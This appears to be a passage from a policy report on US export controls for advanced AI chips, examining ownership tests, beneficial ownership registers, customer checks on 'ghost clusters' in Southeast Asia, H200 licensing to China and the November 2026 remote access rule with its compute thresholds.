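The ultimate-parent test was in force throughout this period and does not rely on a list of companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company anywhere outside the United States if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

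In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and some exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, until further notice, which suggests that BIS thought some exporters had misunderstood the law.

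SemiAnalysis's example of Volvo also shows how the test differs from the affiliates rule. If Volvo wanted to buy B200 chips for a data centre in Sweden, the seller would need a licence because Volvo's parent, Geely, is Chinese. The affiliates rule would not apply unless BIS had put Geely on the Entity List. The affiliates rule would apply to a Swedish subsidiary of a Dubai company on the Entity List, but the test would not, because the United Arab Emirates is not in Group D:5.

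The ultimate-parent test applies only to advanced chips and related products, whereas the affiliates rule extended all of a listed owner's restrictions to its affiliates. For some owners, these restrictions cover everything subject to American export rules.

Greenberg Traurig advises exporters to identify the customer's parent and its headquarters before they ship. This is easy for Volvo, but BIS's guidance does not define "ultimate parent", and it is harder to classify a company with three equal shareholders, or one whose founder owns a fifth of the shares but holds most of the votes. If a Chinese start-up moved its head office and management to Singapore, its classification might change without anyone selling a share, although BIS could dispute whether the move was real.

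### Beneficial ownership registers

Unlike the ultimate-parent test, which identifies a company, a beneficial ownership register is meant to identify a person. Governments introduced these registers mainly to fight money laundering and tax evasion. Companies report their beneficial owners to an official registry, keep the information up to date, and can be fined for false or missing entries.

The usual ownership threshold is 25%, the maximum allowed under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering. Most registers also cover people who control a company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the directors. Access to registers varies more. Britain's register is open to everyone, but the European Union's highest court ruled in 2022 that general public access violated owners' privacy.

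Singapore and Malaysia matter most for ghost clusters because many of the intermediaries and their data centres are there. The table compares their company registers with the American one.

| | Singapore | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threshold | More than 25% | At least 20% | At least 25% |
| Control without shares | Included | Included | Included |
| Companies covered | Most companies | Most companies | Since March 2025, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state |
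| Nominees | Must disclose whom they act for | The company must report the person behind the nominee | The company must report the person behind the nominee |
| Who may see the owners | Mainly public authorities | Mainly public authorities | Mainly public authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |

Because the Malaysian threshold is lower, Malaysia's register would include all five friends if each owned 20% of a company. In Singapore, none of them would reach the threshold, and if none had control by other means, the company would have to report its senior managers instead.

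Nominee directors are common in Singapore because every company there must have at least one director who lives locally, and many foreign owners hire one to meet this requirement. Since 2025, companies have had to file with the registry the names of the people behind their nominee directors and shareholders. The public can see that someone is a nominee, but only the authorities can see who is behind them.

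Under the affiliates rule, BIS would hold an American exporter responsible for knowing who owned a customer in Singapore or Malaysia, but the exporter cannot search either country's register of beneficial owners. It can buy a company profile that lists the direct shareholders, look up any shareholders that are themselves companies, and so on up the chain. The search often ends at a holding company in a place where shareholder lists are not public, such as the Cayman Islands, where Aolani has one. After that, the exporter has to rely on the customer's own documents or pay a screening company.

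BIS officials can ask Singapore or Malaysia for help, but the answer will be only as accurate as what the company reported, because registries do not routinely check bank records to see who paid for the shares. However, a false entry is an offence that prosecutors can charge, and it may be easier to prove than diversion.

### The American register after 2025

The United States began collecting ownership reports in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting. Companies formed abroad and registered in an American state still had to report, but did not have to name their American owners.

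The exemption removed a possible source of information about American server dealers with foreign owners, though perhaps not about the largest ones. The original law already exempted companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and over $5 million in annual American sales, so Aivres, which has billions of dollars in sales, may never have had to report.

American banks still have to identify the beneficial owners of their business customers. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes changes to this duty that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026. The proposal would make permanent an exemption that spares banks from collecting the information again each time a customer opens another account. WilmerHale welcomed this because it sees little value in collecting the same information twice. Collecting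 it again is useful when the owners have changed, however, and Megaspeed changed hands twice in 2023. The other main changes concern immigration status and the use of Social Security numbers, and would do little to identify a hidden corporate parent.

### One Chinese company and three ways to get a cluster

Suppose a woman named Lin owns all of Parent, a company headquartered in Shanghai. Parent is on the Entity List, and the affiliates rule is back in force. Parent wants computing power from a cloud company in Singapore, which will buy the chips. Parent could arrange this in three ways.

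- **Chain:** Parent owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of the cloud company. Unrelated investors own the rest.
- **Minority stake:** Parent owns 49% of the cloud company. A Singaporean friend of Lin's owns 51% and votes as she wishes.
- **Contract:** A Singaporean entrepreneur owns the whole cloud company. Parent has no shares but has reserved all the capacity for five years on take-or-pay terms.

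| Test | Chain | Minority stake | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's economic interest | 36% | 49% | None |
| Affiliates rule | Restricted | Not restricted, but a red flag | Not restricted |
| Ultimate-parent test, applied to the buyer | Licence needed | Unclear | No licence needed |
| Register with a 25% threshold | Lin appears | Lin and her friend appear | Only the entrepreneur appears |

The chain gives Parent 60% of 60%, or 36%, of the cloud company's profits. This is a smaller share than the minority stake gives it, but the export rules treat the chain more strictly because each link is a majority stake. Parent can choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the cloud company's directors.

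A longer chain would not affect the result under the affiliates rule, but it could keep Lin off a register that simply multiplied the percentages. A third 60% link would reduce her interest to 21.6%, below the usual threshold but above Malaysia's, and a fourth would reduce it to about 13%, below both. A register that also covers control should still include her if the company reports honestly.

The minority stake is one percentage point below the affiliates rule's threshold. If another listed company bought 1% from Lin's friend, the cloud company would be restricted. It would also be restricted if the friend were a nominee, because Parent would then be the real owner of all the shares. To establish whether the friend is a nominee, investigators could check who paid for the friend's shares and who receives the dividends. If the friend paid for them and keeps the profits, the friend is the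 real owner, even though they do what Lin wants.

Whether Parent is the cloud company's ultimate parent depends on what BIS means by the term. Parent does not qualify if BIS looks only at who holds a majority of the shares, but it may qualify if BIS considers control and can prove that the friend follows Lin's instructions. The exporter would at least have a warning, because Parent's 49% stake would appear in the public company profile.

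The contract passes every ownership test even if everyone has told the truth. The entrepreneur really owns the cloud company, and its ultimate parent company, if it has one, is in Singapore. The tests depend mainly on votes and rights to profits, and Parent has neither. A register that covers "significant influence" would probably not list Parent either, since such rules are not aimed at ordinary business relationships. Under British guidance, for example, a customer, supplier or lender would not normally count. An investigator could argue that the cloud company is a front for Parent, but the cloud company keeps the chips and bears some of the business risk, so it has a reasonable defence.

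Yet the contract may give Parent more direct control over the chips than either shareholding. A shareholder can appoint directors and press managers for capacity, but a customer with the whole cluster already decides what runs on it. Datasection's planned Sydney site is the closest documented case, as far as its filings show, and a list of Datasection's shareholders would not reveal its customer.

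Regulators can detect the contract with an ownership test only if they apply it to the customer as well as the buyer. BIS's data centre rule of November 2026 does this by applying the ultimate-parent test to the companies that use the computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters therefore need to know who rents the chips, and usually only the cloud company can tell them.

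## Customer checks by chip sellers and cloud providers

Sellers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who a customer is and who is behind it. Anti-money-laundering laws have required banks to make these checks for decades, and chip exporters have long had to check their buyers against lists of restricted parties. But until late 2026, US rules generally didn't require a foreign cloud company that already had its chips to make comparable checks on who was behind a customer.

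### What a check involves

A full check on a company that wants to buy or rent many chips has five parts. For each part, the last column gives a fact that it could have revealed.

| Part | What the seller asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registration papers, a working address, the people who sign | INF Tech's headquarters in Shanghai |
| Ownership | Shareholders, ultimate parent, beneficial owners | Inspur's reported stake in Aivres's parent |
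| Source of funds | Accounts, loan agreements, the origin of deposits | Alibaba's deposits with Megaspeed |
| Intended use | Customers already signed up, the kind of work planned | ByteDance's plans for Aolani's cluster |
| Monitoring after the sale | Serial numbers, usage records, changes of owner | Megaspeed's two changes of owner in 2023 |

An identity check catches invented companies, but it would not have helped with Aolani or Datasection, real businesses that trade under their own names. Asking about the source of funds usually reveals more about a ghost cluster, because the owner often can't pay for the chips alone. A supplier that asked how Aolani would pay for its planned cluster would probably have heard about ByteDance, either as the payer or as the customer whose contract had persuaded a lender.

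Chip sellers that ask about intended use mainly want to know whom the buyer will serve, while cloud companies ask what the customer will run, which is harder to verify.

Monitoring matters because the results of the other checks go out of date. Megaspeed had changed owners so recently when it became an official Nvidia partner that an ownership check from the previous week would have given the wrong owner.

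### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check their foreign customers. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of computing power on which customers run their own software. Each provider would have identified a customer's beneficial owners and recorded the customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers would also have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and made sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks.

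The proposal was based on two presidential orders. An order from January 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers, and Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposal appears never to have become a final rule.

It would have missed the clusters in Jakarta, Malaysia and Osaka anyway, because the companies that rent out those chips are foreign and are not reselling an American company's cloud service.

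*Governing Through the Cloud*, also from 2024, went further than the proposal. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to secure their customers' models, record how much computing power each customer used, verify identities and some facts about the work, and in some cases cut customers off. They compared providers to airlines, which also keep records, check identities and turn some people away. They wanted checks on American customers who train the most advanced models too, since a domestic developer could also produce a dangerous model. The rules would also have covered companies that trained models in their own data centres, so that they could not avoid the checks by saying they had no customer.

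The airline comparison works less well for a ghost cluster, because a provider like Datasection could lose most of its income by turning away one customer, while an airline that turns away one passenger loses one fare. Such a provider can still keep good records, but it is much less likely to cut the customer off unless a regulator orders it to.

BIS has since put customer checks into narrower measures, including its January 2026 policy on chip exports to China and its November 2026 remote access rule, which adds due diligence duties. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) explains that the remote access rule is aimed at Chinese companies that use data centres in other countries.

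### What BIS asked about H200 buyers

The January policy let Chinese companies apply to own chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exporters that met its conditions. Some conditions protect American supply. For example, the chips sent to China may have at most half the total computing power that American customers have received in the same product. The conditions on users require the exporter to do the following:

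- Confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no military end user or party on the relevant restricted lists will have remote access to them.
- Obtain a description of the KYC procedures that the final recipient uses to keep such users out, and send it to BIS.
- List the intended remote customers that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
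- If the recipient rents out the chips, verify that it will not pass models trained on them to users whom it has not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees, or give restricted parties access to those models.
- Describe the recipient's physical security.

The list of remote customers is the most useful of these for identifying a strategic user, since it applies the ultimate-parent test to the companies that rent the chips. But BIS required it for chips in China, where nearly every customer would be Chinese anyway. BIS would have learned more from a Malaysian or Indonesian cloud company's list, but such a company generally needed no licence for its chips at the time, so it filed no application that could include one.

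The policy is also stricter about the chips than about the buyers. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter says, but no independent party has to visit the buyer. The exporter may verify the conditions on renting "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", so it can rely on what the buyer tells it.

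BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. It expected 100 more applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but seriously investigating a buyer would take far longer.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes a BIS press release that described the condition as proof that the Chinese purchaser "has adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening". A company can adopt such procedures without having any staff to carry them out.

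### Approved companies with empty offices

In November 2026, New York Times reporters went to the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had approved to build H200 chips into AI servers. They found an empty concrete space in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been, according to *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish version of their article. The 17-month-old company was not in the building's directory, and the reporters found little about it online. Staff at the park's management office had no record of it, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

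The reporters then searched Chinese corporate records and found that two of New Matrix's main owners also appeared in filings of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024, and to its founder, Li Bin. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road.

New Matrix was the second approved company that the Times could not find at its address. In September, the Times had reported that the office of Maginfra, which imported servers from Malaysia, appeared unused. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026) adds that both companies' websites were incomplete and that receptionists did not know either name. The Times also reported that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to Chinese military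 suppliers.

The visits are good evidence that BIS's review missed something simple. Assembling AI servers takes a workshop, staff and a lot of electricity, and BIS could have asked to see them, even though a young company may work somewhere other than its registered address. The ownership evidence is weaker because it connects New Matrix's owners to Wise Road through other companies and does not show that Wise Road holds shares in New Matrix. Even if the affiliates rule had been in force, it would not have restricted New Matrix on these facts alone.

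New Matrix did not reply to the Times. A BIS spokesman said the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks, imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025, and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. These statements do not explain how New Matrix passed. John Rizzo, replying for Nvidia, said that China's armed forces would be foolish to rely on American chips and that Beijing was allowing in very few H200s.

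Rizzo's comment about the military is about motive and isn't evidence of whether Nvidia checked the address. His point about imports is more relevant, because an approval does no harm until someone delivers the chips. In May, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that sales had frozen after Beijing gave Chinese companies direction. Times of AI cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November. No public evidence shows that New Matrix has received any. But if Beijing relaxes its limits, chips already in Hong Kong could reach buyers quickly, leaving little time for new checks.

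### What the licence records added

On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published information from the licence applications. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales.

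Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* asked whether the Commerce Department was rubber-stamping applications. The totals don't support that, since BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips. But they are little evidence of how well BIS checked the buyers, because it could have limited how many chips each buyer got without examining the buyers closely.

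*Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, a blog post by Mark (2026), says that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", and that applications named Maginfra and New Matrix among the companies that could install the chips. If Mark is right, the rating was useless as a check, because it was the same for Tencent and for a company with no visible office.

BIS's reviewers may also have been short of time. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

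The records also show two problems that a check at the time of sale can't solve. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some buyers to its list of alleged Chinese military companies only after BIS had approved their licences. That list does not itself ban exports, but a seller would want to know that a customer was on it. The records also don't confirm deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so an investigator would need later customs or sales data to find out who has the chips.

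Limits on each buyer also depend on what counts as one company. Quartz reported a cap of 75,000 chips per approved company. Alibaba had approvals for exactly that number, but Tencent and its subsidiaries had approvals for 150,000. The cap may have applied separately to each subsidiary, or separately to Nvidia's chips and AMD's.

### Nvidia's 51 percent requirement

In 2026, Nvidia reportedly required its overseas partners to use at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. If this rule applied to a single cluster, a Chinese company could not reserve most of the chips, so the cluster would not meet the definition of a ghost cluster for that company.

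The requirement would have been a serious obstacle to ByteDance's original plan in Malaysia. If ByteDance used 36,000 chips, Aolani would need about 73,500 in total to keep the Chinese share at 49%. Aolani expects to have a little over 48,000 early in 2027, of which Chinese customers could use about 23,500.

The percentage is much less useful for identifying the main user. The table shows four ways to fill a 10,000-chip cluster, all of which would nominally meet the quota.

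| Customers | Non-Chinese share on paper | Largest real user |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company with 4,900 chips and 51 others with 100 each | 51% | The Chinese company, with 49% |
| Seven Chinese companies with 700 chips each and 51 others with 100 each | 51% | Any of the seven, with 7% |
| One American AI developer | 100% | The developer, with 100% |
| One Japanese reseller that acts for a Chinese company | 100% | The Chinese company, with 100% |

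The reported percentage is the same for the first two clusters, but only the first depends heavily on one customer. The American developer is a strategic user, although its cluster easily meets the quota. The last arrangement resembles Datasection's, where NowNaw in Tokyo makes the payments. To classify that capacity correctly, Nvidia would need to know whom NowNaw buys for.

A partner could also meet the quota while running a cluster that serves only one Chinese company, if Nvidia counts capacity across the partner's whole business. Suppose a partner has 4,900 chips in Malaysia, all for the Chinese company, and 5,100 in Thailand for non-Chinese customers. Its capacity would be 51% non-Chinese, even though the Malaysian site is a ghost cluster.

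A customer's share of a cluster also depends on whether it is measured in chips, work done or computing power. If the Chinese company in the table's first cluster keeps its chips busy 95% of the time and the others use theirs 30% of the time, it does about 75% of the cluster's work. If the chips are equally busy, but the Chinese company has Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 petaflops each, and the others have H100s, at about one, its share of the computing power is about 71%. A partner that reported its largest customer, and that customer's share of each site's chips and of the hours they are in use, would tell Nvidia much more than one that reported a single percentage.

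Nvidia can enforce its limit by refusing to sell a partner more chips. That is a strong threat to a company that wants to grow, but it has little force once a company's data centre is full.

### Are sellers the right people to check?

A cloud company can't afford to investigate the finances of every student who rents a GPU for an afternoon, but checks on large customers cost little relative to the sale. A $200,000 investigation would have added 0.2% to the price of the Jakarta racks. Heim and colleagues would limit oversight to the few customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A customer could try to stay below such a threshold by opening several accounts, so the provider would need to add up spending across accounts with the same owner. Even then, the provider could not see what the customer rents from other providers.

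Customers also have good reasons to keep their computing plans private, since a large order can reveal a company's strategy. Even if providers report only to a regulator, as supporters of checks can point out, a foreign customer that gives its name to BIS can't be sure that Congress will keep it private. Mast published the licence information under a power in American export law, and newspapers could then report how many chips Tencent and Baidu had approval to buy. Heim and colleagues expected other governments to have similar concerns, and thought that strict oversight might make it harder for American providers to sell abroad.

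A harder problem is that Nvidia earns money when a partner buys chips, and its agreement with Aolani also includes revenue sharing. According to Mark's summary of news reports on testimony to Congress in December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred questions about customer checks to the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, who had also been involved in obtaining the H200 licences. A general counsel might normally handle both, but the people who assess a customer may then also be working to complete the sale.

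Sellers have reason to be careful, since they can face fines, prosecution and the loss of their right to export. But the penalties BIS reported for 2025 totalled only about 7% of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the Times she was worried that "neither the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing the due diligence needed". Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had the same weakness, because Nvidia was checking its own customer.

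BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring an inspector with no stake in the deal to check buyers, as it already does for chips. The Times raised doubts about New Matrix with only a visit and a search of corporate records. An inspector could do the same before BIS approved a licence, and could also ask to see the workshop.

Resellers would still be a problem, because each company in a chain may know only the next buyer. Quartz reported that Lenovo was one of several companies approved to sell H200s in China, so a Chinese buyer may never deal with Nvidia. New Matrix was approved to assemble servers that other companies would then use, and a check on New Matrix alone would not identify those companies. The H200 conditions also do not apply when Nvidia sells to a dealer inside the United States, and CBS News found that two such customers in California were Chinese-owned.

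The 2024 proposal and the H200 policy were both meant to solve this by making companies further down the chain give information to the companies above them. This works if everyone cooperates, but a reseller has a commercial reason to hide its customers from its supplier, which might offer to serve them directly. The reseller would have less reason to object if it could give the names only to the regulator.

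## The American remote access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a foreign cloud company has needed a licence from BIS to use more than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 330 of its newer B200s, to serve Chinese companies, even if the chips never move. BIS created this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

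The first requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. Some news reports confused the two locations. For example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described new limits on data centres in countries under an American arms embargo.

### Why renting chips was not an export

American export law controls goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power transfers none of them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. It also took the view that letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export,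 as long as the user couldn't download the program or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

BIS issued both opinions years before it restricted AI chips in 2022 and did not withdraw them afterwards, so they also covered rentals of restricted chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would mainly have limited where chips could go. It divided the world into close allies, embargoed countries and everyone else. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that each country in the last group had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end GPUs, which it could double by giving the United States certain assurances.

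The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. This affected cloud companies because a foreign customer might train a model on rented chips and then transfer the weights to its own country. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that a provider could in some cases be aiding a violation, and should ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

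BIS never enforced any of this, but it left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations until November 2026. By August 2026 the administration was preparing a replacement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. Work on the new rule had therefore begun well before Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, although the publicity may have affected its timing.

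The November rule abolished the quotas, the controls on weights and a programme for approving trusted data centres. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) called this one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That description is fair for a cloud company in Chile with only local customers, but for a Malaysian cloud company that serves ByteDance, the new rule is much stricter than the law BIS had actually been enforcing.

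### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24 of the export regulations contains the new control on data centres. Under it, BIS requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips if a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The control does not make the rental itself an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the earlier opinions without overturning them entirely.

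The control covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, when it is sold separately. Foreign manufacturers can't avoid the control by building American chips into their own machines. Many American export rules exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value, but this exemption does not apply here, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS also kept an older rule that extends its authority to certain chips made abroad with American technology.

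A company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the export or transfer. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier that sold Aolani 36,000 chips without asking how such a small company would find enough work for them or pay for them could have trouble claiming it didn't know.

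The customer test is the ultimate-parent test that BIS already applied to buyers, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would count even if all its staff were Singaporean.

The rule covers access that is "direct or indirect" and computing power provided "to or for" the Chinese company, so using a reseller does not remove the need for a licence. For example, Datasection rents its capacity to NowNaw, a Tokyo company. If NowNaw's customer is Tencent, Datasection is giving Tencent indirect access.

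BIS also covered chips first bought for other customers. If a data centre takes on enough Chinese customers after its chips arrive, the change of use counts as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must obtain a licence. BIS can therefore regulate a rental even when no chip changes hands or moves. Because the licence requirement depends on an export or foreign transfer, section 744.24 does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

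The Jakarta deal shows how the duty would pass along the chain if the companies made it today.

1. **Nvidia sells the chips to Aivres in California.** Nvidia still needs no licence, because the sale is not an export.
2. **Aivres ships the racks to Indosat in Indonesia.** Aivres knows that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, has reserved the capacity, so it needs a licence under section 744.24. It needs one because of the destination too.
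3. **Indosat starts the service.** If Aivres had a licence that covered INF's use, BIS would already know who the user was. If Indosat had bought the racks for Indonesian customers and found INF a year later, Indosat would need its own licence before giving INF access.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, so it does not automatically refuse those with a Chinese customer. This is more favourable than its January 2026 policy on H200 sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, which applies a presumption of denial.

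### How many chips exceed the threshold

The licence requirement applies when the Chinese companies' access exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Perkins Coie's figures for the Diffusion Rule give the same number (790 million ÷ 50,000).

The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for ordinary calculations. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half of the work, but BIS does not count that gain.

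| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell chip in an NVL72 rack | 2,500 trillion | 40,000 | 301 |

The two Blackwell figures differ because Nvidia runs the chips at higher power in its liquid-cooled racks. Four of those racks hold 288 chips, just below the threshold, and a fifth would exceed it.

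INF's cluster has 2,304 chips in such racks, or about 92 million TPP, which is 7.7 times the threshold. Indosat could let INF keep four of the 32 racks without a licence. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 chips would have 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold, and only four of its 500 racks could serve ByteDance without a licence.

Under the Diffusion Rule, ByteDance's cluster would have exceeded Malaysia's entire basic quota, while INF's would have taken up only about 12% of Indonesia's. A quota limits the computing power in a country, but officials can't tell from it whether a Chinese company is using most of that power.

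A customer just below the new threshold would need almost two years to do as much computation as INF's cluster can do in three months. That is too slow to keep up with the leading developers of new models, but the customer could still adapt an existing model or run a substantial AI service. The threshold exempts many small businesses without weakening the policy much.

TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental does not affect the calculation. On a plain reading, a provider could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company for five years without a licence, but would need one to rent the company 800 for a weekend.

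### Adding up sites and customers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that a provider can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider runs four racks for ByteDance in Malaysia and four in Thailand as one system, the total is about 23 million TPP and the provider needs a licence.

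A customer that rents four racks from each of eight unrelated providers is harder to classify. No provider has linked its site to the others, though the customer may have connected them with its own software. Each provider may not know about the other seven. Slow connections between the sites would hamper training a single model much more than answering users' questions. Splitting orders is therefore a more practical way around the rule for running models than for training them.

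It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to several combined. Suppose ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre. Each uses about 1.6 million TPP, and together they use almost 16 million. BIS refers to computing power for "companies" in one passage and for "an entity" in another. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to access at the data centre, which suggests that the operator should add the ten together.

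If that is right, section 744.24 covers some clusters that have no strategic user. It also leaves out many ghost clusters, since an American or Japanese company could reserve an entire foreign data centre without triggering the control. BIS is regulating Chinese use of the chips, and the split between owner and user matters only when it conceals that use.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would make the Chinese share easier for both the operator and BIS to measure. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects of industry comments.

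### The exemption for recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. It considers these less of a threat to national security than other AI. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system, and to Chinese online retailers with customers abroad.

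ByteDance's Malaysian cluster as a whole would probably not qualify, because the company reportedly wanted it for AI research as well as to meet customer demand. Part of it might qualify if ByteDance reserved some racks for TikTok's recommendations and the operator could leave those racks out of the total.

The same chips can do either job, which makes the uses hard to tell apart. Even if cloud providers can distinguish training from everyday use, as Heim and colleagues thought, that would not separate a recommendation system from a chatbot, because both are in everyday use. An operator might have to rely on the customer's description, or ask for access to software that the customer would rather keep private. A customer could also begin with recommendations and switch to training later. The operator would then need a licence, but might not notice the change.

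### What owners must find out about customers

BIS requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons" in Macau or Group D:5 countries. In its summary of the rule, BIS gives no minimum ownership percentage and does not list which documents to collect.

The duty to investigate is therefore wider than the licence requirement. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 20% of a Singaporean company that wants to rent 1,000 B200s. The data centre has to look for that stake, but the stake alone does not put the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The stake is a reason to ask whether the company is renting the chips for itself.

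In that summary, BIS also does not limit "control" to shareholdings, so the word could include control by contract. This hardly matters for most ghost clusters, because the strategic user is the data centre's customer, and whether the rule covers that customer depends on where it is headquartered. In the earlier example, Lin's company in Shanghai had three ways to get a cluster, and the older ownership tests treated them differently. Under section 744.24, the supplier or owner needs a licence for all three if the cluster is large enough and someone in the chain knows that Lin's company will use it.

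Control by contract matters more when the customer is an intermediary. A start-up in Singapore, owned entirely by Singaporeans, might rent 1,000 B200s to train a model for Lin's company, which would pay for the work, choose the design and receive the finished model. The start-up would pass any test based on share ownership or headquarters. But the data centre may still be providing computing power "for" Lin's company, and BIS would have a good argument that the data centre needs a licence.

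A check of the start-up's shareholders would find nothing wrong. The data centre would have to ask about the start-up's contracts, including who was paying for the training and who would own the model. BIS could make the duty much clearer by saying that due diligence includes those questions. Otherwise, a cautious operator will ask them and may lose the customer to a competitor that checks only the shareholders.

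### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the eventual user is. BIS believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other destinations that BIS treats as sensitive, including Armenia and Bahrain.

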